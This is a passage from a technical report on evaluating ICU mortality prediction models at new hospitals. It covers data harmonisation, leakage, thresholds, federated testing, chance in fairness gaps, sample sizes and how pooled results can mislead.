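In the earlier example, doctors at hospital A order a lactate test only for patients who worry them, while at hospital B the test is routine and having a result is unrelated to risk. If A also records temperature in whole degrees Fahrenheit and B does not, a flexible model can distinguish the hospitals even after the evaluator has removed their names from the data.

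The model is trained on a random half of all the patients and learns three risks: 25 percent for tested patients at A, 5 percent for untested patients at A, and 11 percent for everyone at B. These risks are also correct for the other half, and the AUROC is 0.66.

Suppose the model is then used at hospital C, which records temperature as A does but tests routinely as B does. The model makes predictions for C's patients as if they were at A, and its AUROC is 0.5. Splitting the data by hospital would have revealed this problem beforehand. A model trained only on A has an AUROC of 0.5 at B, and a model trained only on B predicts 11 percent for everyone, so its AUROC at A is also 0.5.

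Here the two hospitals have the same death rate. If the rates differ, a random split adds another distortion, which Zech and colleagues found in pooled X-rays. The model scores better just by recognising which patients come from the hospital with more disease.

Published results fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of ICU mortality models and found higher AUROCs in data from single hospitals than in data from several. The models may have learned local habits, but outcomes at the single hospitals may also have been easier to predict.

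### Making the records comparable

The first practical step is to align the variables, units and outcome definitions. Unit errors are often easy to spot, but differences in what a variable means are harder to notice. A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dl equals 106 µmol/l, so if a program reads 106 as mg/dl, a patient with nearly normal kidneys will appear to have kidney failure with an impossibly high creatinine.

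Researchers can borrow definitions instead of writing their own. Murphy, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Core Critical Care Data Dictionary With Common Data Elements*, used structured rounds of expert consultation to agree on a common set of definitions. Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *A common longitudinal intensive care unit data format (CLIF)*, converted the records of nine US health systems to one format. A laboratory result in CLIF keeps the hospital's own label, such as "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED", beside the standard label "Hemoglobin", so researchers can check the translation later. CLIF also includes agreed limits for removing obvious errors, such as a heart rate of 1,000.

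Even a shared format leaves decisions to the evaluator. CLIF's data dictionary lists "Expired" and "Hospice" as separate ways of leaving hospital. If 90 of 1,000 patients die in hospital and another 30 go to a hospice, the outcome rate is 9 percent without the hospice patients and 12 percent with them. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator must make the same one for every hospital.

Times need the same care, because nurses may enter vital signs at the end of a shift. CLIF's *change log* for May 2026 distinguishes the time of entry from the time of measurement. Suppose a nurse measures a very low blood pressure in hour 23 and enters it in hour 26. The reading belongs to the first 24 hours by time of measurement, but a model running at hour 24 would not have had it. An evaluator who uses the time of measurement will therefore overestimate how well the model works at the bedside, especially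 at hospitals where staff enter readings late. Some hospitals record only one of the two times, so the evaluator should ask staff there when they usually enter readings.

Next, the evaluator removes hospitals or variables that cannot be matched. More than a quarter of the eICU hospitals have no records of drug infusions, so a model that uses vasopressor doses would process all of their patients as if they had received none. The evaluator can either leave out those hospitals or train a version of the model without the variable. Leaving out hospitals shrinks the test and probably favours those with better records, while retraining means testing a different model from the one the hospital is considering. If a hospital without the variable intends to use the original model anyway, the evaluator should test that model there with the variable missing, as it would be in use.

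### Keeping training and test data apart

No patient should appear in both the training and the test data, so the evaluator assigns all of a patient's stays to the same set. Otherwise, when a patient returns to the ICU, a model trained on one stay can predict the next better than it would predict a new patient's. Grouping stays by patient is impossible within HiRID, where repeat admissions can't be linked, and easy to overlook when combining MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

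A developer can also mistakenly use the same hospital both to choose a model and to test it. Suppose a developer builds 30 versions of a model, picks the one that performs best at hospital D and reports its performance there as external validation. The chosen version's lead is partly luck, so it will probably do worse at the next hospital. The developer needs to test it at a third set of hospitals, used neither for training nor for choosing among versions. Public databases make this separation difficult, because someone who has spent years developing models on MIMIC has already chosen features and settings that suit it.

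The same separation applies to preprocessing, such as rescaling measurements and filling in missing ones. The patient in the first worked example had a rescaled blood pressure of −0.6 and a predicted risk of 20 percent. Suppose the mean blood pressure at the target hospital is 10 points higher than in the training data, and the evaluator rescales with that mean instead. Her rescaled value becomes −1.1, and her predicted risk rises to 24 percent although her condition is the same, because the evaluator has changed the model. Adjusting to local averages may be a sensible remedy, but it needs to be tested separately.

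### The threshold and the local benchmark

Evaluators should also choose the rule for setting the threshold before anyone looks at the test outcomes. A fixed threshold of 10 percent risk requires no data from the target hospital. Singh and colleagues set the threshold at the target hospital's death rate, which can come from the previous year's records. Some evaluators instead choose a threshold at each hospital that gives, for example, a 20 percent false negative rate. This uses the test outcomes and makes the overall false negative rate the same everywhere, so a model that badly underestimates risk at one hospital appears to miss no larger share of deaths there than elsewhere.

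The last step is to train a local model on only the target hospital's patients, as a benchmark for how well a model can perform there. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 at the source hospital and 0.78 at the target, where a local model reaches 0.80. Local training could recover only 0.02 of the 0.07 drop. The rest probably reflects poorer records or patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. The same comparison can be used for fairness gaps. If the false negative rates of two groups differ by 15 percentage points with the imported model and by 14 with the local one, moving the model between hospitals is not the main cause of the gap.

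The evaluator should test the local model on patients it was not trained on. Otherwise the benchmark will be too high. With few patients, the benchmark may instead be too low, as an early study of eICU found.

### An early test in eICU

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays from the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 suitable stays each. They divided the data evenly into training and test sets, keeping all of a hospital's stays in the same set. Their model is now dated. It was a logistic regression with 82 features, mostly first and last values from the first day, and no information about treatment. But the study addressed whether results from the training hospitals predict results at new ones, which is still an important question.

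Within the training hospitals, five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating) gave an AUROC of 0.854 and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.998. Results at the new hospitals were somewhat worse on average, with AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.933 and ratios from 0.56 to 1.43. At the hospital with the lowest ratio, 56 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. Some of the spread is due to chance, because a hospital with 500 stays may have only about 45 deaths.

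Cross-validation over many hospitals therefore predicted the typical result at a new hospital well, but not the result at any particular one. The overstatement may have been small because the model was too simple to learn separate rules for each hospital, and because the habits of many hospitals partly cancel out. A more flexible model trained on three hospitals might not do as well.

Johnson and colleagues then compared the multi-hospital model with local models at the largest test hospital. They set aside 500 patients for testing and trained local models on increasing numbers of the remaining patients. The multi-hospital model had an AUROC of 0.849. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 with the smallest training set to only 0.796 with 2,400 patients. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

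This supports training on many hospitals, but the comparison put the local models at a disadvantage. At eICU's overall death rate, 2,400 patients include about 216 deaths, which is few for a model with 82 features. A local model with ten well-chosen features might have done better. An evaluator who uses a local benchmark should plot its performance against the number of training patients, as this study did. If the curve is still rising, the benchmark understates how well a local model could perform with more patients.

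### How often researchers test at new hospitals

Most ICU models have never been tested at a hospital that did not contribute to their development. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies, published before December 2023, that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7 percent) included such a test. The share rose from 7.1 percent in 2018 to 23.9 percent in 2022.

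On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospitals (95 percent credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). The change ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and about half of the models lost more than 0.05.

Several selection effects influence this average:

- Researchers who plan an external test may build sturdier models from the start. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that the untested models might lose more. If the other 488 would lose 0.08 on average, the figure for all 572 would be 0.074, twice the published one.
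- When a study compared several algorithms, the review used the one that had done best in the internal test. Some of that algorithm's lead was probably luck, which would make the fall at the new hospital look larger.
- In 5.5 percent of cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.05. The likely explanation is that the new hospital's patients were easier to predict, and such gains offset real losses elsewhere. This is why the review recommends reporting a local benchmark.

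The choice of hospitals was also narrow. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. The average therefore mostly describes how well models transfer to or from one Boston hospital and the hospitals that used one telehealth service. It is weak evidence about a hospital in Germany, and even weaker evidence about one with fewer resources.

The AUROC also may not reveal serious problems, since it doesn't measure calibration or the timing of alerts. In a 2019 sepsis competition that the review discusses, AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. But the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

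### Testing without moving patient data

Researchers rely on public databases partly because hospitals are reluctant to share records. In a federated evaluation, the model is run at each hospital, so the records don't have to leave. Rojas and colleagues tested a mortality model this way on 111,440 admissions at 39 hospitals in nine health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the health systems, and the model performed worse than it had at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, where they had trained it.

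An earlier version of the paper (2024), which covered eight systems, explains the method. The researchers trained the model on 17,139 Rush admissions from 2019, 2022 and 2023, using 30 predictors from the first 24 hours. They published the model file and an evaluation script, and each site ran both on its own CLIF database. Every site used the same program to select adults who reached the ICU within 48 hours of entering hospital in 2020 or 2021 and stayed at least a day. Rush's test patients came from the same pandemic years, so differences between Rush and the other sites are not due to testing in different periods.

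In that version, the three Chicago systems had the highest AUROCs, at 0.81 to 0.83, and Emory and the University of Minnesota had the lowest, at 0.74. At the 30 percent threshold Rush had chosen in advance, net benefit ranged from 0.006 at Emory and Oregon Health & Science University to 0.025 at the University of Chicago.

Oregon also had the best Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The model overestimated deaths there, which matters a great deal to staff who act on a 30 percent risk. But the error had little effect on a score averaged over mostly low-risk patients, so an evaluator who asked each site for only one overall score would have ranked Oregon first.

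The same approach suits fairness testing. Black patients made up 7 percent of admissions at one system and 66 percent at another, and a script can return the counts of flagged and missed deaths for each group without revealing any individual record. However, the evaluator never sees the raw data and depends on each site to have translated it correctly. Respiratory charts, for example, sometimes show a patient on a ventilator and on nasal oxygen at the same time because staff copied an old entry forward. The shared script should therefore also return simple checks, such as the range of each variable and the share of values missing.

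Joining CLIF takes considerable work by data scientists and clinicians at each site. CLIF now lists 12 active sites with 62 hospitals and more than 808,000 patients. The PhysioNet repository offers MIMIC-IV in CLIF format, so researchers can test their scripts before sending them to hospitals.

### When the target hospital lacks complete outcomes

Hospitals record nearly all in-hospital deaths, but whether they record organ failure often depends on a test that staff order for only some patients. A hospital considering a model may also have no outcomes ready to analyse. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to estimate a model's average error at such a hospital by combining its patients' measurements with incomplete outcomes from the source hospital.

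Suppose the source hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients. Staff ordered the test for 400 of the younger patients and 50 of the older ones. Among those tested, the model's average error is 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones. The target hospital has 400 younger and 600 older patients and no test results.

| Method | Estimated error at the target |
|---|---|
| Average over the tested source patients | 0.12 |
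| Correct only for who was tested | 0.14 |
| Correct only for the different mix of patients | 0.19 |
| Correct for both | 0.22 |

Correcting for one problem still leaves the estimate too low. The full correction is

error at target = average over source patients of [p_T(X) / p_S(X)] × [D / π(X)] × L,

where p_T(X) and p_S(X) are the shares of patients with measurements X at the target and source, D is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, π(X) is the probability of having it, and L is the model's error for that patient. Older patients are three times as common at the target, and only a quarter of them had the test at the source, so each tested older patient counts 3 × 4 = 12 times. The estimate thus depends heavily on 50 people.

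To make the estimate steadier, Ulichney and Coston add a second model that predicts the clinical model's error from a patient's measurements. They average these predictions over the target patients, then use the weighted source patients to correct the errors in those predictions. Small inaccuracies in the weights or the second model then affect the estimate less than they would in the simple formula.

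The method needs four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same measurements, whether staff ordered the test is unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same measurements have the same risk at both hospitals, so P(Y | X) has not changed.
- Every kind of patient at the source has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient found at the target is absent, or extremely rare, at the source.

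The available data can't confirm the first two assumptions, and both are doubtful in intensive care. The first may fail because doctors order a troponin test, which detects heart damage, when a patient has chest pain or looks unwell, and the model's data may not record either. Differences in treatment can break the second. In simulations that violated either assumption, every method became more biased as the violation grew.

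Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU with a model trained at one hospital whose patients were close to average in age and ethnicity. Of the three targets, one had younger patients and more African Americans, one had more white patients, and one had more older patients. The first experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. They made outcomes less likely to be recorded for older people. Their method was the least biased at all three targets, but its advantage in overall accuracy was less clear. A method that corrected only for patient mix was about as accurate at one target, and a method that corrected only for testing was about as accurate at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

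The second experiment used real results from four tests, including troponin and blood oxygen. For low blood oxygen at one target and for a marker of heart strain at two, the unadjusted source figure was well below the new estimate, so a hospital relying on the source figure might have expected too much of the model. The experiment shows that the methods disagree, but it can't show which is right because nobody knows what results the untested patients would have had. The first assumption is also especially hard to accept here, because the model used only demographics, admission details and the type of unit, and doctors see far more when they decide whom to test.

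An evaluator can check the method on deaths by hiding one hospital's death records, estimating the model's error there, and comparing the estimate with the actual error calculated from those records. A large discrepancy would be a good reason not to trust the method, though a close match would not guarantee that it works for troponin.

Researchers can also apply the method to one patient group at a time by averaging over only the target patients in that group. It could in principle estimate a false negative rate too, by dividing the share of patients who have the outcome and go unflagged by the share who have the outcome. The eICU experiments measured only the average absolute error. For a small group that staff at the source rarely tested, the weights would be very large, and collecting outcomes for a few hundred patients at the target would probably be more informative.

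## Reading the results hospital by hospital

Testing a model at several hospitals gives a separate result for each patient group at each hospital. Some of the differences between these results will be due to chance, and these can be large because the smaller groups in intensive care often have only a handful of deaths per hospital. Combining the hospitals provides more data on each group, but the combined result can hide gaps between groups within hospitals or show a gap that no single hospital has.

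### Moving a model among ten hospitals

Singh and colleagues trained their 14-feature model separately at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the other nine. They used 1,631 patients per hospital, the number available at the smallest of the ten, and repeated the analysis on 100 random subsamples. The gaps in the table are between the minority group (African American, Hispanic and Asian patients) and all other patients.

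| Measure at the target hospital | Median | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 | 0.778 to 0.832 |
| Change in AUROC from the source hospital | −0.018 | −0.065 to +0.032 |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.725 to 0.983 |
| Absolute gap in false negative rate | 9.2 points | 4.6 to 16.8 points |
| Absolute gap in calibration slope | 0.159 | 0.076 to 0.293 |

The models typically lost little AUROC, but their predictions were too extreme. If the calibration intercept is zero, a slope of 0.853 means that 3.5 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 2 percent die. The group with the lower false negative rate varied from one pair of hospitals to another.

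The change in AUROC is uncertain because each model's result at its own hospital came from only the tenth of the sample not used for training. That is about 163 patients and, at a death rate of 7 percent, about 11 deaths. Some of the apparent gains and losses must therefore reflect chance variation in the source hospital's results.

Singh and colleagues also combined the hospitals into four US regions, with 5,000 patients for each. The median AUROC was almost the same, at 0.804, and the median slope rose to 0.968. The larger training samples could explain much of the better slope, because a model overfits less when trained on more patients. The median absolute gap in false negative rate fell to 4.0 points (middle half 1.8 to 7.4).

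Two of the larger regional gaps were in the West. The share of deaths missed there was higher in the minority group by 6.4 percentage points for a model from the Midwest (95 percent interval −7.7 to 17.4) and by 8.1 points for one from the Northeast (−3.8 to 19.7). Both intervals include zero. The study also reports a t-test in which both gaps were above zero (p = 0.00001), but this is weak evidence if the test treated the subsamples as independent. Subsamples of the same patients overlap, so drawing more of them lowers the p-value without adding any deaths to the data.

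### Shift tests and a causal graph

Singh and colleagues compared the hospitals' patients using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares how similar patients are to others in their own hospital with how similar they are to patients in another. If the two hospitals have the same distribution of measurements, the two similarities should be about equal. Every pair of hospitals and every pair of regions differed significantly, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration, so it was a poor guide to where a model would fail.

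The researchers then used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to look for the variables behind the shifts. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two become unrelated once other variables are held constant. Finally, it uses the data to work out the direction of the remaining links where possible.

The resulting graph has direct links from the hospital to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. The other measurements differed between hospitals only through these variables. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained only some of the variation. Race had direct links to four vital signs, four laboratory tests and planned surgery, and the hospital also had direct links to four of these nine features. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why a relation learned at one hospital may not hold for the racial groups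 at another.

The graph depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm allows for unmeasured common causes, but it assumes that there are no feedback loops and that no two effects cancel exactly, since that would make related variables look unrelated. Analyses of this kind also usually assume that a patient's condition doesn't influence which hospital the patient is in, although hospitals transfer their sickest patients to larger centres. A "direct" link only means that none of the other recorded variables explains it. The link from race to blood pressure could run through insurance, living conditions or treatment, which the model didn't include. The researchers replaced missing values with the average, so a hospital's testing practices could appear in the graph as a difference in its patients' blood. They describe the graph as a summary of statistical relations, not as evidence about the effects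 of treatment.

### The margin of error of a single gap

In the earlier two-group example, the model missed 25 of 100 deaths in group A and 8 of 20 in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error measures how much such a figure would typically vary by chance. For a false negative rate p based on n deaths, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the same formula for sensitivity, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. For a gap between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add up:

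standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = √(0.0019 + 0.0120) ≈ 0.118, or about 12 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 11.8, or roughly −8 to +38 points, so the model may perform slightly better for group B or far worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B having only 20 deaths. Increasing group A's deaths tenfold would lower the standard error only from 11.8 to 11 points.

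The formula is unreliable when there are very few deaths. If the model misses none of four deaths, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true miss rate were known exactly. As one remedy, Whittle and colleagues describe adding two missed and two flagged deaths before calculating. The estimate then becomes 2/8, or 25 percent, with a suitably wide interval.

Researchers sometimes mistake a wide interval for evidence of fairness. *P-WIN deployment*, an October 2026 study of a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's ICU, reports that the model detected 83 percent of events in white patients and 57 percent in Black patients. The study concluded that the model was fair across the groups because the 26-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But the published intervals for the two groups imply a range of about 0 to 52 points for the gap, so the true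 gap could be very serious.

### Absolute gaps when the true gap is zero

Researchers often average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. Chance makes this average positive even for a perfectly fair model. If chance produces a gap of +10 points at one hospital and −10 at another, the average gap is zero but the average absolute gap is 10 points.

When the true gap is zero and chance errors follow a normal distribution,

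average absolute gap = √(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.80 × standard error.

When the true gap is zero, the median absolute gap is about 0.67 times the standard error. Suppose the model in the example really misses 27.5 percent of deaths in both groups. With 100 deaths in one group and 20 in the other, the standard error of the gap is 10.9 points, so hospitals of this size would show an average absolute gap of 8.7 points. Adding more hospitals of the same size would not reduce this average.

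Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects many common summaries, including the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. For the variance of performance across groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Subtracting the average squared standard error therefore gives a better estimate of how much the true values vary. A confidence interval needs a further correction, because resampling the patients adds more chance variation. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that performed equally well for 100 groups of 50 people each. In 1,000 attempts, ordinary resampling never produced an interval that included the true variance of zero, even with the first correction. With both corrections, 99.7 percent of the intervals included zero.

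### How much of the eICU gap chance could explain

The following calculation is this report's own, not Singh and colleagues'. It assumes that the model misses 30 percent of deaths in both groups, both groups have the same death rate, and deaths are independent. The death rates of 4, 7 and 9 percent roughly cover the middle half of the hospitals in the study (3.9 to 9.3 percent). The minority group's share of patients is a guess. The last two columns show the absolute gaps that chance alone would produce.

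| Test sample | Deaths in minority group | Other deaths | Standard error | Median gap | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,631 patients, 9% die, 30% minority | 44 | 103 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 2.6 to 9.5 |
| 1,631 patients, 7% die, 15% minority | 17 | 97 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 3.8 to 13.9 |
| 1,631 patients, 4% die, 15% minority | 10 | 55 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 5.0 to 18.1 |
| 5,000 patients, 7% die, 15% minority | 53 | 297 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 7.9 |

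The observed median was 9.2 points for hospitals and 4.0 for regions. Under these assumptions, chance could account for most or all of the typical gap. Chance would also explain why the gaps had no consistent direction and why they were smaller in the larger regional samples.

Hospital 338 is an extreme case, with only 74 patients (3.2 percent) in the minority group. A random sample of 1,631 of the hospital's patients would include about 52 of them, and at a death rate of 7 percent, about four would die. Each death the model missed would then add 25 points to the group's false negative rate, and chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of nearly 19 points. Singh and colleagues noticed that this hospital's gaps differed considerably from those at the other hospitals and attributed the difference to its small minority group.

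Repeating the analysis on 100 subsamples can't solve this problem, because every subsample draws on the same few deaths. The 90 hospital pairs also share patients, so they aren't independent tests. Nine models were tested on the same patients at hospital 338, so if the four who died happened to be hard to identify, most of the nine would show a gap.

None of this shows that the models were fair. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero, a median absolute gap of 9.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.6 points. With a standard error of 12.0 points, the correction from Lum and colleagues leaves √(13.6² − 12.0²), or about 6 points, for true variation between hospitals. It leaves about 11 points if the standard error is 8.3, and none if it is 15.8. The published median is therefore compatible with either no real gaps or substantial ones. Telling which is true would require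 the actual number of deaths in each group at each hospital.

### How many deaths are enough

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs

deaths per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between false negative rates of 25 and 35 percent requires about 325 deaths in each group. The average eICU hospital has about 87 deaths in total.

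Extra deaths in the larger group only slightly reduce the number needed in the smaller one. If the larger group has five times as many deaths, the smaller group still needs about 208, for a total of 1,248. At a death rate of 9 percent, that means nearly 14,000 patients. Even with an unlimited number of deaths in the larger group, the smaller one would need about 180.

Whittle and colleagues suggest a confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide for measures such as sensitivity. Estimating a false negative rate of 25 percent that precisely requires 288 deaths. If the rates in two groups were each estimated this precisely, the interval for the difference between them would still be about 14 points wide, because it reflects the uncertainty in both estimates.

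General rules for external validation are less demanding. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. They warn that such rules can be wrong for a particular model. In their own example, a COVID-19 model, estimating the slope precisely required 408 patients with the outcome. All of these figures are for one population, so an evaluator comparing calibration between groups needs adequate numbers in each.

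If the data already exist, the evaluator can instead calculate the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect. This is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 33 points in the example with 100 and 20 deaths. Reporting this figure beside the result helps readers interpret a finding of no gap. *KAISEN* points out that this finding may mean that there is no disparity, that the check examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small.

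### Confidence intervals and models for several hospitals

Combining hospitals provides more deaths, but patients at the same hospital share its staff, equipment and habits, so their outcomes and the model's errors tend to be more alike than those of patients chosen from many hospitals. If an evaluator has 20 deaths from each of ten hospitals, and the correlation between missed deaths at the same hospital is 0.05, the variance of the false negative rate is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large as for independent patients. The 200 deaths then give only as much precision as about 103 independent ones. Gaps between groups may be less affected, because a hospital habit that affects both groups equally cancels out.

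A confidence interval that ignores similarities among patients in the same hospital may be too narrow. The block bootstrap, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) used in research on hospital nursing, avoids this by resampling whole hospitals. With 40 hospitals, the evaluator draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps every patient from each hospital drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. The method needs a reasonable number of hospitals, because five or ten can't represent the variety of hospitals elsewhere.

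#### Borrowing strength

A multilevel model estimates the average gap and the variation between hospitals together. It pulls each hospital's gap towards the average, and pulls hardest where the hospital has few deaths. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × hospital's own gap + (1 − w) × average gap, with w = τ² / (τ² + standard error²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between hospitals. Suppose the average gap is 4 points, τ is 6, and one hospital has a measured gap of 15. If its standard error is 12, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 6.2 points. If its standard error is 4, w is 0.69 and the estimate is 11.6.

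These estimates are usually more accurate overall than the raw gaps, but they can be badly wrong for an unusual hospital. If a small hospital has a true gap of 15 points because of faulty sensors, the model's estimate will be much closer to the average gap. The evaluator should report the raw counts as well.

A hospital that contributed no data has no measured gap. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) faced a similar problem when predicting patient outcomes for 20 hospitals left out of the training data. It could use only the effects common to all hospitals, because it could not estimate each new hospital's own adjustment. An evaluator can still give a prediction interval, the range in which a new hospital's true gap is likely to fall. With an average gap of 4 points, a standard error of 2 for that average, and τ of 6, the interval is 4 ± 1.96 ×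 √(6² + 2²), or about −8 to +16 points. This range is more useful than the average to a hospital considering the model. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to calibration, with a curve for each hospital and prediction intervals for the variation between them.

A model can also improve its estimate for a small patient group by using data from overlapping groups. For example, data on all Black patients, all women and all older patients can improve an estimate for older Black women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable results from such a method for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The risk is again that the model hides a problem specific to one combination of characteristics.

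Researchers who follow TRIPOD-Cluster, the reporting guideline explained in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, describe how a model's performance varies between hospitals or other clusters. Its 19-item checklist also covers differences in definitions and measurements.

### How a pooled result can mislead

Pooling patients across hospitals can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose each of two groups has 100 deaths at each of two hospitals. At the first hospital, the model misses 20 deaths in group 1 and 25 in group 2, a gap of +5 percentage points. At the second, it misses 25 in group 1 and 20 in group 2, a gap of −5. After pooling, the model has missed 45 of 200 deaths in each group, so the gap is zero even though the model performs unequally at both hospitals.

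Pooling can also create a gap. In the next example, the model misses 20 percent of deaths in both groups at hospital A and 40 percent in both at hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Group 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The pooled gap is 12 points only because most of group 2's deaths were at hospital B, where the model does worse for everyone. The evaluator should find out why the model misses so many deaths there, rather than change the training to favour group 2.

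Pooling can even reverse the difference between the groups. Suppose the model missed 22 percent of deaths in group 1 and 18 percent in group 2 at hospital A, and 42 and 38 percent at hospital B. It would perform better for group 2 at both hospitals, but with the same numbers of deaths as before, the pooled miss rates would be 26 percent for group 1 and 34 percent for group 2.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, proved an identity that measures this effect. Applied to false negative rates, it is

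pooled rate for a group = average rate across hospitals + covariance(relative share, rate).

The average counts each hospital by its total number of deaths. The relative share is the group's share of a hospital's deaths divided by its share of all deaths. The covariance is positive if the group is more common at hospitals where its rate is higher. In the table, group 2's average rate is 30 percent. Its relative share is 0.4 at A and 1.6 at B, and the covariance is

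0.5 × (0.4 − 1) × (20 − 30) + 0.5 × (1.6 − 1) × (40 − 30) = 6 points,

which gives the pooled rate of 36 percent. For group 1 the covariance is −6, which gives 24 percent. The term is zero if the group's share is the same at every hospital. Real shares vary widely, as they did among the health systems that Rojas and colleagues compared.

### Gains that shrank within hospitals

You et al. used the identity to examine conformal prediction. A conformal prediction set lists the outcomes that remain plausible for a patient (death, survival, both or neither). The method uses data from earlier patients to choose a cutoff so that the set includes the true outcome for a target share of patients, here 90 percent. This target applies to patients as a whole, so the share can be lower in a particular group or hospital.

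The study used records of 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals. It grouped patients by whether they had a particular measurement (urine output or bicarbonate), not by race. The researchers compared a single cutoff for everyone with a separate cutoff for each group, and measured how far the worse-served group was from the 90 percent target. They tested three kinds of model and split the hospitals between training and testing in ten ways. In the table, a positive number means separate cutoffs brought the result closer to the target.

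| Model | Gain with patients pooled (95% interval) | Average gain within hospitals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 points (1.73 to 3.17) | 0.45 points (0.06 to 0.83) |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.34 (−0.08 to 1.07) | −0.23 (−0.47 to 0.02) |
| Neural network | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.94) | 0.04 (−0.23 to 0.30) |

Separate cutoffs appeared to help all three models when the researchers pooled the patients. Within hospitals, the gain was much smaller for logistic regression and almost nil for the neural network, and the decision trees showed a small loss. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole hospitals, 76 of which served as test hospitals at least once. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, all three within-hospital intervals include zero, so the loss for the decision trees may be due to chance.

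The causes differed between models. For the decision trees, the sign changed when the researchers gave each hospital the same weight for both groups, so the covariance explains the reversal. For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the pooled gain disappeared because errors in opposite directions no longer cancelled.

Calculating gaps within each hospital brings back the problem of small numbers. In a simulation by You and colleagues with two hospitals and two groups, one method was truly better than the other on a pooled measure. With 25 patients in each group at each hospital, the test favoured the wrong method or found a tie 64 percent of the time. With 1,000 in each, this fell to 2 percent. An evaluator therefore needs to show each hospital's results with intervals, and a pooled result with the weights stated.

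The study also found that, with separate cutoffs, the decision trees' sets included the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients but only 16.1 percent of those who died. Because fewer than 11 percent of patients died, the overall figure could stay close to the target even if nearly all of the errors were among them.

### A Boston benchmark model tested at Stanford

*Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) examined a neural network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Harutyunyan and colleagues had trained it on MIMIC-III as a benchmark, which several dozen research teams had since used to compare methods. Röösli and colleagues tested the model in Boston and then on 6,066 Stanford patients, before retraining it on Stanford data.

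The study compared patients with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) with privately insured patients, and Black patients with white patients. The estimates of deaths in the last column are based on each group's death rate and share of patients, and on the test set size implied by the published confidence intervals. These estimates are not from the study.

| Trained at | Tested at | AUROC | Deaths flagged | Medicaid patients | Black patients | Approximate deaths, Medicaid and Black |
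|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.861 | 25.5% | Worse | Worse | 25 and 30 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.827 | 18.6% | No meaningful difference | Worse | 100 and 33 |
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.872 | 18.4% | Worse | Much worse | 15 and 4 |

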